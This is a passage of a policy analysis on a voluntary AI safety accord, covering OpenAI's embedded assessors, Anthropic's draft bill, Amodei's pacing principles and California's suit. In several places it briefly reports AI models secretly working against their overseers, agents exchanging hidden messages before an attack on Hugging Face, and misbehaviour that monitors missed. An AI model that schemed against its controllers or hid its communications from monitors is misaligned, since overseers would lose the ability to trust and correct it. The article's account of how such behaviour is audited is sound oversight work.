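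It is less clear what the task force could do to a company that kept quiet, since the accord provides no penalties. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so its chairman's role might matter if a signatory falsely claimed to have kept its promises. There is no obvious public sign that the FTC has threatened such a suit.

### The four layers in early December

The 3 December deadlines result directly from the accord. Stan took them from a White House statement, and the table compares them with what the companies had made public by 6 December.

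| Layer | Deadline | Public sign of action |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by 31 December and have minimum standards by 31 January | No plan announced under the new deadline |
| Internal review team | Form a team by 31 December | No prominent announcement of a new team |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire an auditor by 31 December | OpenAI named four outside assessors in November |
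| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January | OpenAI already had a safety committee; no prominent announcement of a new one elsewhere |

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named an auditor for the accord. They may still have taken steps to comply, because companies often hire auditors and set up committees without announcing it, and none of the deadlines had passed. No signatory appears to have published an auditor's finding under the accord. The closest equivalent was a November report by the evaluation group METR on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of its models. The report led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). NPR did not connect the report with the accord, and Anthropic had already promised, before signing, to admit outside evaluators.

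The White House's wording is firmer for some layers than for others. The companies "committed to" minimum standards for their controls but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor's job has also changed slightly. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls operate as intended, while in the December statement the company hires one "to monitor model safety". Taken literally, that is a broader task that could include judging whether the controls are good enough. But a phrase in a press statement gives an auditor little basis for asking questions the company would rather avoid.

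The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can apparently write its own. The accord's signatories had agreed to work out standards together, but the December meeting doesn't seem to have produced any joint standards. Semafor's report of the meeting, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still described the accord as "nonbinding".

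Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the standards they would presumably use. Auditors who start early could point out weaknesses before a company settles its standards, but if they help write the standards, they will later be checking their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had warned about this conflict of interest in November. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of AI systems, so she would benefit from strict rules on who may carry them out.

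Desai supported the accord's call for outside assessments but complained that it did not define who was qualified to do them or what independence required, so two companies could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. She wanted assessors to disclose their commercial ties before starting work, explain their methods and submit to independent quality reviews. She also wanted them to report what they had left out, because customers might take a favourable report on a few controls as approval of the whole system. The December deadlines don't address any of this, and a company could meet the first one by signing a contract for a narrow review on 31 December.

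### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, before there was a deadline, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work within the company as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training, and may talk to the staff responsible.

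Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models secretly work against the people meant to control them. They will look for signs that training rewarded this behaviour, try to provoke it in tests, and check whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models. They will also assess whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice the behaviour.

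METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. This goes beyond checking that controls work as intended, and a search like this might have found the agents' messages before the attack on Hugging Face. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that one training run.

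Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, but he approved of all four choices.

#### What the assessors can't do

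The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI show how limited an embedded assessment can be. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

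Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased models, so the public report could leave out the kind of system that caused the most alarm. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, will receive the full findings. If the work is on schedule, the committee could have them by the end of January, when the signatories aim to hold their board meetings. Transluce can also take a dispute to the committee, but its published terms give it no power to delay a model.

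Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, so it doesn't have to please a paying client. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the limits on its work, and OpenAI can't demand that it remove a finding just because it's unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

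The restrictions on talking to employees drew the sharpest criticism. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This matters for a review of safety culture because an engineer with a serious complaint may not want the company to know who made it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

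OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that there were no established standards for embedded evaluations. That is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, and companies need to protect their secrets, but it does less to justify OpenAI's overall conduct because Sam Altman had promised much more in September.

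#### Whether the accord was the reason

On 12 September, after Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Responding to the November announcement, Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had invited credible organisations to do valuable work "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but he wanted it to be clear that the company had not met Altman's pledge.

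OpenAI presented the programme as a way of living up to its commitments in the accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but he suspected that the company was retreating from Altman's earlier pledge, because the announcement didn't mention it. He hoped he was wrong and that the pilots would lead to fuller access. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, was less hopeful. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

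The timing suggests that OpenAI would probably have brought in assessors without the accord. A week before the signing, it published principles for outside assessors, which gave the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). The day after the signing, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) attributed the new interest in such work to the industry's calls for pacing in September. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or their findings had little influence on decisions.

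The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to drop a stronger promise. Its third layer sets no minimum level of access, so OpenAI could measure itself against an easier promise than Altman's. One omission in an announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI used the accord this way. But if other companies also use it to drop stronger promises, Mowshowitz's "nonzero" progress would be smaller than it looked in September.

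### Anthropic's draft bill

The accord's signatories had written that it might make sense to write the four layers into law. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was the clearest sign that a signatory was working on a law, but the accord was at most part of the reason for it, because Anthropic had already set out a legislative plan in June, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. That plan would require frontier developers to publish summaries of their test results, issue regular reports on risk and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

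Safety advocates objected that the leaked bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

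Even so, Anthropic's bill would have given the government more power than the accord does. The advocates were comparing the bill with what Congress might otherwise pass. Their objection to its court test seems right, since OpenAI's outage of 4 July would probably not have met that test, just as it would not have met the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

A court test protects companies from officials who misuse their power, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the restrictions on its own models. A law could provide for a judge's review without setting such a high standard. For example, it could let officials suspend a model for a few days while a court considered the evidence.

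The dispute over state laws was partly about drafting. In its June plan, Anthropic had written that federal law should override state rules only in a "surgical" way and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. Within days of the criticism that followed the leak, it acknowledged that the bill's wording on this was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The accord's critics had obtained less from the signatories on the missing penalties.

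### Amodei's five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it (Amodei, 2026). He proposed five principles as the minimum for effective legislation. All five would be legal duties, so even those that resemble the accord's layers would go further than the accord.

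His first principle is a requirement to assess risks. The accord's first layer calls for monitoring but not for an overall assessment that an outsider could challenge. Anthropic's June plan, with its regular risk reports, gives an idea of what such a duty might involve.

The second principle, testing and auditing, is the closest to the accord because it covers much the same ground as the third layer. Unlike the accord, it would legally require companies to hire an auditor, though lawmakers would still have to guard against weak audits.

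Amodei's third principle is embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI plausibly satisfies the accord's wording, but by Transluce's account it would fall short of Amodei's standard. A law based on his principle would not let OpenAI limit evaluators to six weeks and a handful of models, unless lawmakers defined "employee-like" very loosely.

The fourth principle, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, has no counterpart in the accord. In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new frontier model to develop the next. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic voluntarily adopted one of 14 days.

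Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait restricts it much less than the 90-day wait Amodei proposes as law would. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. Its researchers could use each new model for 76 days under the 14-day wait, but under the 90-day wait they would always be working with the previous model, which would interrupt the feedback that worries Amodei. Anthropic presumably chose the shorter wait because a company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind.

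The fifth principle is pacing, which the accord also lacks. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, one company can pause an expensive project and still do very little to slow the industry.

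#### How Mowshowitz and others responded

Mowshowitz agreed with much of Amodei's advice on legislation. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees on both points. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only within the narrowest limits. He thought liability was vital but not enough alone, because it gives companies too weak an incentive.

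Mowshowitz disagreed more deeply with Amodei about Anthropic's strategy. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top" by showing other companies that responsible practices work. He said that when recruits tell rival employers they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, the rivals often take more interest in it. Mowshowitz liked this example and accepted that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems. But he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and he pointed out that Anthropic's success also encourages others to race to build it.

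This disagreement also matters for the accord. The four layers are mostly a plan for running a company carefully, so they are much more valuable if Amodei is right about the risks than if Mowshowitz is.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, called Dario Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thought an international agreement was probably necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

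Amodei's essay came out two months after the accord, but its main ideas, embedded evaluators and pacing, did not come from the accord, since they were already in his first essay. Signing evidently did not persuade him that voluntary steps were enough.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Federal proposals had not yet taken effect when California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, the same day the company announced its embedded assessors. Transluce's own announcement was dated three days earlier, so the programme was not a response to the suit. The suit relies on existing state law and concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, so the accord does not deserve credit for it.

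The state is asking the court for financial penalties and an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI may win, and such cases can take years. But the company has to answer the allegations before a judge, and it cannot choose the judge or decide how much evidence the state may request.
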